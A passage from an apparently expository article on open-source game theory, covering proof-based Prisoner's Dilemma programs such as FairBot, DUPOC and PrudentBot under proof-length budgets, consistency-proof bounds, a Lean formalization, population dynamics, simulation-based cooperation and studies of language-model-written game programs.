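DUPOCₖ therefore defects and CUPODₖ cooperates, as in the unlimited case. This result holds at every budget, whereas results from the bounded Löb theorem hold only above some threshold budget. The same reasoning shows that a program and its mirror image always make opposite moves against each other. For example, the mirror image of CIMCIC is DIMDID, which defects if it finds a proof that its own defection implies its opponent's. CIMCIC is unexploitable too, so it defects and DIMDID cooperates.

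The argument that DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates assumes that the two programs have equal budgets. Suppose CUPOD has budget k and DUPOC has budget m, where m has more than k binary digits. Any sentence that names DUPOCₘ is then too long for CUPODₖ to prove, so CUPODₖ cooperates. The proof system S can prove this from the length of the sentence alone. If m is large enough, DUPOCₘ finds that proof and cooperates too. Its owner then gets 2 instead of the 3 that a budget equal to CUPOD's would have earned. If CUPOD has the much larger budget, both programs defect.

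### If the system treats C and D differently

The 2022 problem concerned any system that meets some general conditions on proof length, but the solution covers only S. How much of the solution depends on the way S represents the two moves?

The two proofs in this argument need not have equal length. Suppose DUPOCₖ found a proof that CUPODₖ cooperates. Exchanging the constants c and d would turn it into a proof, of whatever length, that DUPOCₖ defects. Since S is sound, DUPOCₖ would defect. But finding the first proof makes DUPOCₖ cooperate, which is a contradiction, so its search must fail. CUPODₖ's search fails for the same reason. The result would therefore hold even if d took two characters to write and c only one.

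If the system fixes what the moves are, exchanging C and D in a proof may not give another valid proof. Suppose C is the number 1, D is the number 0, and plain numbers name the programs. The axioms of arithmetic treat 0 and 1 differently, so a proof that CUPODₖ outputs 1 might have no counterpart showing that DUPOCₖ outputs 0. The same problem arises when programs handle each other's code as text, as in Critch and colleagues' examples, because C and D are different characters with different codes.

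In such a system, the symmetry argument no longer excludes the two middle rows of the table. The outcome may still be the same, because DUPOCₖ cooperates only if there is a proof of at most k symbols that a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails. Whether such proofs exist is a separate question, and the outcomes of several other matches depend on it even in S.

### A failure that is too expensive to certify

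One might hope that S can always prove the failure of a search within the same budget as the search itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* refutes this with a program called AntiBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that it defects:

```
AntiBotₖ(opponent):
    if S proves [AntiBotₖ(opponent) = D] in at most k symbols then return C
    else return D
```

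Suppose S had a proof of "AntiBotₖ defects" with k symbols or fewer. AntiBotₖ would find it and cooperate, so S would have proved a false sentence. S is sound, so there is no such proof, and AntiBotₖ defects. The sentence is therefore true only because a search with budget k fails, but it can't be proved within that budget.

AntiBot is a bounded relative of the contrary player G, which cooperates exactly when PA can't prove that it does. PA can prove neither that G cooperates nor that it defects. S can prove that AntiBotₖ defects, but only with a proof longer than k.

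### DUPOC against CupodTrollBot

AntiBot is an artificial case, but the same difficulty affects a match with a much simpler opponent. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CUPOD:

```
CupodTrollBotₖ(opponent):
    if S proves [opponent = CUPODₖ] in at most k symbols then return D
    else return C
```

When CupodTrollBotₖ plays DUPOCₖ, the sentence it tries to prove is false. A sound system cannot prove a false sentence, so the search fails and CupodTrollBotₖ cooperates, whatever the budget. DUPOCₖ cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBotₖ cooperates. The proof must show that CupodTrollBotₖ's search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. Both programs cooperate if such a proof fits within k symbols; otherwise DUPOCₖ defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBotₖ gets 0.

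The difficulty comes from how CupodTrollBot is written. If it compared the two texts directly, as CliqueBot does, S could prove the mismatch in a few lines, and DUPOCₖ would cooperate for large k.

Simulation can lead to the same problem. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does, so it cooperates with any program that defects against DefectBot. DUPOCₖ defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with it. But to prove that DBot cooperates, DUPOCₖ has to prove that its own search fails when it plays DefectBot.

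These matches all depend on how short S's proofs of part of its own consistency can be. Let Con(n) be the sentence "S has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols". S proves Con(n) for each particular n by a finite check. Suppose S has a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBotₖ cooperates with DUPOCₖ. Then "DUPOCₖ = CUPODₖ" has no proof of up to k symbols. A contradiction implies every sentence, so any proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols would yield a proof of that sentence within k symbols. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves Con(n) for an n just below k in slightly more than k symbols. More exactly, n is k − O(log k), and the proof has k + O((log k)²) symbols.

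A near converse also holds. S can refute "DUPOCₖ = CUPODₖ" in a few lines, so a proof of that sentence in at most k symbols would lead to a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k. If S could prove Con(n) in a little less than k symbols, for an n slightly larger than k, DUPOCₖ would have the proof it needs.

### How long a proof of consistency up to n must be

Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 how long a system's shortest proof of its own consistency up to n must be. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) recounts that Friedman proved it needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0, and asked whether some polynomial in n is always enough. Pudlák later showed that a polynomial is enough.

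AntiBot helps explain the lower bound. Suppose S proved in at most n symbols that AntiBotₙ defects. Checking that proof would take about E(n) symbols, where E is the proof expansion function, and would prove that AntiBotₙ finds it and cooperates. The two proofs together would form a contradiction of about N = n + E(n) symbols. S can carry out this argument, so adding a few lines to a proof of Con(N) gives a proof that AntiBotₙ defects. Every such proof has more than n symbols, so a proof of Con(N) must have nearly n symbols. If E is a polynomial of degree d, N grows like n^d, so the number of symbols in a proof of Con(N) must be at least roughly the d-th root of N. With the degree-16 bound for S, this argument guarantees only about the sixteenth root.

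The lower bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If S proved its full consistency, it could prove Con(n) for any particular n in about log n symbols by applying that theorem to n. This would contradict the lower bound, because n^ε eventually exceeds every multiple of log n.

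The simplest upper bound comes from listing every text of up to n symbols and checking that none is a proof of a contradiction. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, note that the number of texts is exponential in n. The polynomial bound relies on a partial definition of truth. A consistent system of this kind can't define truth for all its own sentences, but it can for sentences up to a given complexity. It can then prove that every line of a short enough proof is true, so the last line isn't a contradiction.

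| Method or result | Symbols needed to prove Con(n) | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound | at least n^ε | a wide class, including PA |
| Pudlák's sharper lower bound | at least a fixed multiple of n/(log n)² | systems with Rosser's C-rule |
| Pudlák's linear upper bound | at most a fixed multiple of n | systems with that rule and finitely many axioms |
| Pudlák's general upper bound | at most a polynomial in n | a wide class, including PA |
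| Checking every text | exponential in n | any consistent system that can carry out the check |

Rosser's C-rule allows a proof to go from "something has property F" to "a has property F", where a is a new name. Later lines can use a instead of repeating the description F, which makes proofs shorter.

None of these results settles the match between DUPOC and CupodTrollBot. The open question is whether S can prove Con(n) in n symbols plus a small correction. The general lower bound is too low to rule this out, and the upper bound is too high to guarantee it. The linear bound doesn't cover S, because PA has infinitely many axioms. Even if it did, it would allow a proof of, say, 5n symbols, which is far too long for DUPOC.

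A requirement this exact may also depend on the style of formal proof used in S. Freund and Pakhomov cite results showing that proofs can be translated between the usual styles with at most a polynomial increase in length. A polynomial bound therefore stays polynomial when the style changes, but a proof of n symbols could become one of 5n or n². Two systems with the same theorems might in principle give different outcomes for the same match.

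*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* covers 78 pairings of twelve programs and proves the outcomes of 69. The other nine, including DUPOC's matches with CupodTrollBot and DBot, depend on this question, and the paper proves the outcome under each answer. In its population experiments, it assumes by default that the required proofs don't fit, then repeats the analysis under the opposite assumption.

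### PrudentBot with a proof budget

Without limits on proof length, PrudentBot's second test needs PA+1 to prove that an opponent like FairBot defects against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues asked, in their ninth problem, whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* gives one that runs both tests in S with the same budget k. This version may not play like the original. The table lists its move first and assumes large k.

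| Opponent | If proofs of failure don't fit | If they fit |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| CUPOD | D, C | D, D |
| DUPOC | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| Its own copy | D, D | C, C |

If the proofs don't fit within the second test's budget, this program defects against FairBot and against its own copy, as the PA-only PrudentBot does. S has no counterpart to PA+1 here, so the only remedy is to increase that budget.

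Pudlák's upper bound implies that a polynomially larger budget is enough. DUPOCₖ defects against DefectBot unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. S can prove in a few lines that DefectBot defects, so such a proof would yield a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k symbols. For large k, this is less than 2k symbols, so a proof of Con(2k) gives a proof that DUPOCₖ defects against DefectBot, and the length of that proof is polynomial in k. If PrudentBot keeps the budget k for its first test and uses this polynomial length as the budget for its second, its second test against DUPOCₖ succeeds.

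DUPOCₖ must also prove, within its own smaller budget, that PrudentBot's longer search succeeds. The proof that PrudentBot finds may be much too long for DUPOCₖ to write out. However, *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes a method that constructs the consistency proofs in polynomial time, and a weak system of arithmetic can prove that the method works for every n. DUPOCₖ only needs to apply this theorem to a particular number, which takes about log k symbols. The bounded Löb theorem then applies, and both programs cooperate for large k. Two copies of this PrudentBot cooperate for the same reason. These results assume that what is known about PA also holds for S, which seems safe because S adds only two constants and an axiom about them.

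By the lower bound, a proof that DUPOCₘ defects against DefectBot needs at least about m^ε symbols. If m is large enough, the proof exceeds PrudentBot's second, larger budget, so PrudentBot defects and DUPOCₘ defects too. Similarly, the unlimited PrudentBot can't prove that a FairBot using PA+1 defects against DefectBot, so those two programs also defect against each other.

#### An opponent that uses a stronger system

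A larger budget may help much less if the opponent searches for proofs in a stronger system. Suppose PrudentBot uses PA and plays a DUPOC with budget k that uses PA+1. PrudentBot then needs a PA proof that PA+1 has no contradiction up to about k symbols. Such a proof exists, since PA can check every text up to that length. Pudlák conjectures, however, that no polynomial in k bounds the length of these proofs. If so, PrudentBot's budget for this search would have to grow faster than any polynomial in k.

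Freund and Pakhomov explain that nobody has proved this conjecture because it would imply that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but can't find one quickly. Whether this is true is one of the best-known unsolved problems in mathematics.

Even if short proofs existed, the argument for cooperation would still need a general theorem that one method always produces the required proofs. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* shows that, for consistency statements about PA+1, even PA+1 can't prove such a theorem for any method.

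A stronger system doesn't always cause this difficulty. Freund and Pakhomov study *slow consistency*, which is weaker than the consistency of PA. It is the statement that the x-th fragment of PA is consistent whenever a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value at x. PA can't prove slow consistency, so adding it as an axiom gives a stronger system. Yet PA has polynomial-length proofs that this system is consistent up to n. With a polynomially larger budget, PrudentBot could therefore deal with a DUPOC that uses this system.

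*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a person who trusts only a system weaker than PA and wants to know whether to search for a contradiction in PA. If conjectures like Pudlák's are true, any proof this person accepts can rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. Such a proof may therefore fail to convince them that the search is pointless.

### The other open problems from 2022

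Besides DUPOC against CUPOD and the bounded PrudentBot, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* addresses two more of the ten problems.

The fifth asks what happens when CUPODₖ plays CIMCICₖ, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's. The two aren't mirror images, so symmetry doesn't help. Critch and colleagues had already excluded the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates. The remaining three outcomes correspond to three cases:

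- If CIMCICₖ finds its proof, both cooperate.
- If CIMCICₖ finds nothing and CUPODₖ finds a proof that CIMCICₖ defects, both defect.
- If neither finds a proof, CUPODₖ cooperates and CIMCICₖ defects.

Neither search can succeed unless S has a proof of Con(n) in about n symbols, so this problem remains open. Without length limits, CIMCIC is equivalent to FairBot, and the result is the last of the three.

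The sixth problem, DUPOC against DIMCID, is now solved. DIMCID defects against any given program once its budget is large enough. DUPOCₖ then finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates with it, because that claim is false, so DUPOCₖ defects too.

This answer depends on DIMCID defecting against CooperateBot, which corrects Example 5.3(a) of the 2022 paper, where DIMCID cooperates. The Löbian argument for DIMCID's defection doesn't use the opponent's move. The mistake is easy to make because CooperateBot never defects, so it seems that DIMCID's cooperation can't imply CooperateBot's defection.

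The tenth problem also involves a failed search, but in a game with a third move, "encroach", which is more tempting than defecting and does more harm. The task is to build CDEBot, a program that first looks for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroaches if it finds neither. It should cooperate with DUPOC and reach mutual defection with EUPOD, which encroaches unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues explain that CDEBot's second search somehow has to take into account that the first one failed. Giving the first search a much smaller budget would at least make its failure easier to prove.

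### How far the Lean proofs can be trusted

The new results come with proofs in Lean, which establish what the programs do without running their searches. The project's roughly 159,000 lines contain about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Its human authors designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months.

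A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof, so a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. The project leaves no proof unfinished and adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. Machine checking matters for arguments about proof length, where people can easily overlook a few extra symbols. The DIMCID example shows that a claim about these programs can be wrong even when it looks obvious.

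The kernel can't check whether the definitions describe the intended game. An error in the definition of proof length, for instance, could lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem. To trust the results, a reader has to check ten definitions, including those of S, proof length, bounded provability and a program's choice of move. The project also relies on an existing Lean library for arithmetic, Gödel numbering and the basic definition of a proof.

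## What the results show about rational play

Two FairBots cooperate, but so do two CooperateBots, even though either CooperateBot owner would do better by switching alone to DefectBot. The argument for calling the FairBots' cooperation rational is that neither of their owners would gain by submitting a different program.

### Checking the equilibria

The table confirms this by listing the payoffs Row could get with any program X when Column submits FairBot.

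| X's move | FairBot's move | Row's payoff | Can it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 2 | yes, for example if X is FairBot |
| C | D | 0 | yes, if X cooperates but PA can't prove it |
| D | D | 1 | yes, for example if X is DefectBot |
| D | C | 3 | not if PA is sound |

Row can get at most 2, which FairBot already earns, and the same is true for Column.

Two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium, since no program gets more than 1 against DefectBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves more generally that if a pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the two programs that always make those moves are a program equilibrium. Letting programs read each other's code therefore adds equilibria to the Prisoner's Dilemma without removing mutual defection.

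FairBot against DefectBot is not an equilibrium, because both owners get 1 and DefectBot's owner could get 2 by switching to FairBot. If these were the only two programs available, FairBot would be the safer choice. Against FairBot it earns 2 while DefectBot earns 1, and against DefectBot both earn 1. CooperateBot complicates the choice, because DefectBot earns 3 against it and FairBot earns only 2.

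Critch words the definition of program equilibrium more strictly, requiring that any switch lower the payoff of the player who makes it. Taken literally, this excludes both the FairBot pair and the DefectBot pair. Row can replace FairBot with CooperateBot and still get 2 from Column's FairBot, or replace DefectBot with FairBot and still get 1 from Column's DefectBot. Two CliqueBots do meet the stricter condition, because any change to a CliqueBot's text lowers its owner's payoff by at least one point. FairBot can't meet it because it cooperates with many different programs, so the other player can switch among them without getting a lower payoff.

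### A different game from the Prisoner's Dilemma

One objection is that the owners aren't playing the Prisoner's Dilemma at all, because they choose programs instead of moves. The dominance argument assumes that Column's move stays the same when Row switches from C to D. If Row replaces FairBot with DefectBot, Column's FairBot switches to D too, and Row's payoff falls from 2 to 1 instead of rising to 3.

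Cooperation between FairBots shows that the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma alone don't force defection. The outcome also depends on whether each player's choice can affect the other's move. The result doesn't refute the dominance argument, and it gives a player who can't read the opponent's code no reason to cooperate.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* makes this precise with a theorem about games in which programs may see only part of each other. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program they submit, anything it observes and any move, they could have submitted another program that looks the same to the opponent and makes that move. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which neither randomises between programs have the same outcomes as the original game's Nash equilibria in which neither randomises between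 moves.

Suppose Row's program cooperates in some equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row could replace it with a program that defects but looks the same to Column's program. Column's program would then make the same move as before, and Row would gain one point, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. The same argument applies to Column, which leaves only mutual defection.

For example, suppose each player can only test the other's program on a fixed list of inputs. Row can submit a program that acts like FairBot on every listed input and defects on all others. If the real match isn't on the list, Column's move can't depend on what Row's program does in that match. When programs read each other's full code, no two different programs look the same, so the theorem doesn't apply and cooperation is still possible.

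### Defecting at the last moment

Another objection comes from *causal decision theory*, which recommends the act with the best causal consequences. Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms, which will print their moves at the same time. The first has found its proof and is about to print C. The second's output can't affect that, so a causal decision theorist would say that the second should print D, because its owner would then get 3 instead of 2.

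Critch argues that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates, so this outcome is "simply not attainable by any agent under any circumstances". The opponent can't treat its move as independent of FairBot's, even though neither program's output causes the other's. Critch compares the case to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which someone has already predicted your choice and arranged your reward accordingly.

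To see what goes wrong with the advice, we can write it into a program:

```
LateDefector(opponent):
    if PA proves [opponent(LateDefector) = C] then return D
    else return D
```

Both branches return D, so PA proves that LateDefector always defects. FairBot finds no proof that LateDefector cooperates, so it defects too, and both owners get 1. The advice relies on the opponent having read FairBot's code, but following the advice would require the program to do something that FairBot's code doesn't do.

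The proof that FairBot can't be exploited assumes that its formal system proves no false claims about its opponent's move, and that each computer runs the code the other program read. A hardware fault could make a computer print D after its FairBot had computed C, and the owner would then get 3. But that would break the match's rules, and an owner couldn't write it into the code as a strategy.

Critch concludes that causal decision theory is inadequate for programs that reason about each other's source code, but the example supports a narrower conclusion. An owner who follows causal decision theory can still submit FairBot, because the submitted code is one of the causes of the opponent's move. The theory gives poor advice only if we apply it again to the program's final output, after the opponent has read the code. Critch also points out that each program benefits from its decision through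 the opponent's prediction, which happens before the program prints its move.

### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so we can't tell from the definition which to expect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* investigates this with a library of eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four that simulate their opponent against other programs.

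- **TitForTatBot** runs its opponent against CooperateBot and makes the same move.
- **DBot** runs its opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move.
- **OBot** cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its own opponent's move.

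The experiment keeps the payoffs of 3 for exploiting and 2 for mutual cooperation, but gives 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Players may choose a program at random with fixed probabilities. This gives infinitely many equilibria, but a computer can list the *extreme* ones, the corner points that can be averaged to produce all the rest. The 21 extreme equilibria fall into three groups.

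| Group | Extreme equilibria | Probability that both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. The only other programs that appear in these equilibria are CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and neither appears in all of them. DUPOC is necessary because of the payoffs against the three cooperative programs.

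| Row's program | Against CooperateBot | Against TitForTatBot | Against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or DUPOC | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OBot | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| DBot or EBot | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| CUPOD | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Suppose Column chooses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DUPOC the rest of the time. Row gets 2 from any of the cooperative programs, so the equilibrium fails if another program averages more than 2. DefectBot averages 3c, so c can be at most 2/3. OBot averages 2c + 3t, which also can't exceed 2. The largest possible c + t is therefore 8/9, at c = 2/3 and t = 2/9, so Column must choose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, the minimum is 1/4.

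#### From random starting points

The paper then uses *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of a large population in which programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common. If xᵢ is program i's share of the population, uᵢ its average payoff and ū the average payoff of the whole population, the share changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC all survived in 955 of them. Only DUPOC and TitForTatBot survived in 30, only DUPOC in 8, and only DUPOC and CooperateBot in 7. DUPOC's final share was never below 15%.

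A simplified case shows why populations can leave mutual defection even though it is an equilibrium. Suppose DUPOC makes up a share x of a population and the rest are DefectBots. A DefectBot gets 0 in every match, while DUPOC gets 0 against DefectBots and 2 against its copies, so it averages 2x. Its share therefore grows at the rate 2x²(1 − x), which is always positive but extremely small when DUPOC is rare. Starting from one in a million, DUPOC needs about 250,000 units of the model's time to double its share.

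These results depend on which programs are in the library. The paper repeated the analysis with four libraries, each containing the previous one.

| Library | Extreme equilibria | Populations reaching full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven programs (without CUPOD) | 21 | 100% |
| Eight programs | 21 | 100% |
| Ten programs (with CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot) | 35 | 97.5% |
| Twelve programs (also with CIMCIC and DIMDID) | 69 | 100% |

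DupocTrollBot works like CupodTrollBot but defects only against DUPOC. DefectBot scores 3 against it and DUPOC scores 0, so DefectBot has an advantage over DUPOC. In the ten-program library, 23 populations were still defecting after a billion units of time. Adding CIMCIC restored full cooperation, because DupocTrollBot doesn't defect against it. CIMCIC also survived in every run, so DUPOC wasn't the only proof-based program that could support cooperation.

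None of the four libraries contains PrudentBot. Including it might have mattered because CooperateBot survives in most runs. The effect depends on a question the previous section left undecided, whether a system's proofs that a search fails can fit within the search's own budget. If they can't, the paper's bounded PrudentBot earns the same as DefectBot against the three cooperative programs, so it wouldn't disturb their equilibria. If they can, PrudentBot averages three times CooperateBot's share plus twice DUPOC's share. Against a mixture of two-thirds CooperateBot and one-third DUPOC, it would average about 2.67, and that mixture would no longer be an equilibrium.

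Whether the proofs fit also affects two matches in the eight-program library, DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot. The results above are for the case where they don't fit, so DUPOC exploits both opponents and gets 3. If they do fit, DUPOC cooperates and gets 2. The equilibria then form five groups, with two more partly cooperative ones, and 959 of 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, rather than all of them. The other 41 were still defecting after a billion units of time.

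### When programs see only part of each other

Critch accepts that perfect exchange of code would be extreme for two people but calls it "trivial for computer systems". Sending a file is easy, but it is harder to guarantee that the opponent will run the file it sent, because its owner could show FairBot's code and run DefectBot. Players may also have only partial information, such as a few observations of the other program's behavior.

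*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* models partial information by giving each program a probability for every program its opponent might be. The program works out which of these candidates it would cooperate with, and it cooperates if their total probability is at least α, a threshold the paper calls *caution*.

This rule makes DUPOC exploitable. Suppose α is 0.8 and, given DUPOC's information, the probability that its opponent is a program that provably cooperates with it is 0.85. DUPOC cooperates, but the opponent may still be DefectBot. In that case the proofs about the candidates are still correct, but they don't cover the actual opponent.

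The paper measures *transparency* as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a player's information removes on average. If the opponent is equally likely to be any of eight programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits, because identifying it takes three yes-or-no answers. Transparency is 0 if the information removes none of this uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it. With *behavioural* information, programs are harder to tell apart the more often they make the same moves, and with *syntactic* information, the more similar their code is.

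The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium, measured in steps of 0.01.

| Caution | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Players then have about as much uncertainty about their opponent as if it were equally likely to be any of three programs, so they can cooperate without knowing exactly which program they face. At a caution of 1, cooperation does require that knowledge, because below full transparency there is always some probability that the opponent is DefectBot.

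Below the threshold, populations almost always end in mutual defection. The exceptions are three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency, where populations keep cycling among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot. At a caution of 0.8, for instance, this happens when transparency is between 0.13 and 0.15. Both players cooperate in about a fifth of matches there, averaged over time.

The value of 0.48 is specific to this library and this kind of information, and a single threshold may not exist. The value also assumes that proofs of a failed search don't fit within the same budget. If they do, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at higher levels of caution it also occurs at some low levels of transparency and not in between. The paper leaves open whether more transparency always allows more cooperation in some general sense. More information helps a program detect a defector,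 but it also changes what every other program does.

### Cooperating by simulation

Proof search isn't the only way to make cooperation robust. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed *ε-grounded FairBot*, which simulates its opponent but avoids the endless regress of two programs that simulate each other:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε, return C
    otherwise, return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
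```

When two copies meet, each simulation has a probability ε of cooperating at once and otherwise starts another simulation. The probability that the chain continues beyond n programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 1/ε. For ε = 0.1, that is ten programs, and the probability of going beyond 100 is about 1 in 38,000. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that called it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate for any ε above zero.

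The random cooperation makes ε-grounded FairBot slightly exploitable. DefectBot gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. More generally, suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's average payoff is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is at most 1/2, a program gets its highest expected payoff against an ε-grounded FairBot, which is 2, by always cooperating (p = 1). Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. If ε is greater than 1/2, an owner gains by switching to DefectBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a limit of 2/3 instead because it uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting.

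#### The cost of simulating

Whether simulation or proof search takes less computation depends on the opponent. Two ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.01 run about 100 nested programs on average, which is far less work than a blind search for a proof. But as Critch and colleagues point out, a proof-based program can also finish quickly if it tries the right proof first. A simulation also has to run calculations that a proof could skip, such as a DUPOC opponent's long proof search.

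Simulations may never halt when each program has to run more than one other. In a three-player game, suppose each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. If q is the probability that a program halts, then q = ε + (1 − ε)q², because both simulations must halt. For ε below 1/2, this gives q = ε/(1 − ε), which is only 1/9 when ε = 0.1. The programs can avoid this problem by using the same random numbers, so that all simulations at the same depth stop together.

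Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied the general case in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025). They proved a counterpart of Tennenholtz's theorem about the outcomes programs can reach, for simulation-based programs that share a source of random numbers. They also showed that simulation-based programs without such a source can't reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

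#### Simulation against proof

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* proves that ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. Let A be the sentence that FairBot cooperates and B the sentence that ε-grounded FairBot does. PA proves every line:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | FairBot's code |
| 2 | A → B | ε-grounded FairBot's code |
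| 3 | □B → B | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | B | Löb's theorem applied to line 3 |

Line 2 holds because ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at random or copies FairBot's move. Line 2 has no box, unlike the corresponding line for two FairBots, because ε-grounded FairBot responds to its opponent's move, not to what PA can prove. FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates.

Proofs in PA also have to cover a program that makes random choices, so the note gives the program a string of random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates at once when the first three bits are all zero. The proof then has only two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and strings that don't.

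The match with CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. This is line 2 with CIMCIC in place of FairBot, so CIMCIC finds its proof directly from the code.

PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The note lets PrudentBot accept a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, both programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

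With this change, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium, as long as ε is small enough given the payoffs. Two owners can therefore choose different programs from these four without agreeing on one beforehand. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them.

### Programs written by language models

In two papers from 2025, language models wrote programs for games of this kind. Neither paper reports a model writing a program that searches for proofs.

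Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. For each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when random strings replaced all the names in the code, so it wasn't relying much on labels such as "Tit for Tat".

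Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had another model, Kimi K2, write programs that played each other. Before each of nine revisions, the players saw the opponent's previous code and the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first programs did the most to analyse their opponent's code. Later versions were simpler, mostly variants of Tit for Tat, which responds to the opponent's earlier moves. In a more complex game about collecting coins, one program simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move.

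We can conclude little about the one-shot game from these results, because each Prisoner's Dilemma match lasted ten rounds and a program could reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to players with different instructions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population told to avoid deception and exploitation was stable, but so was one told to deceive when deception was advantageous.

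In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, o4-mini read the opponent's code and wrote a program in response, then revised it using error messages and game results. The paper presents the model's reading of the code as a practical substitute for formal proof. The method quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games, where both players always received the same payoff and so neither could gain by exploiting the other. Its results were unstable in a more complex food-gathering task.
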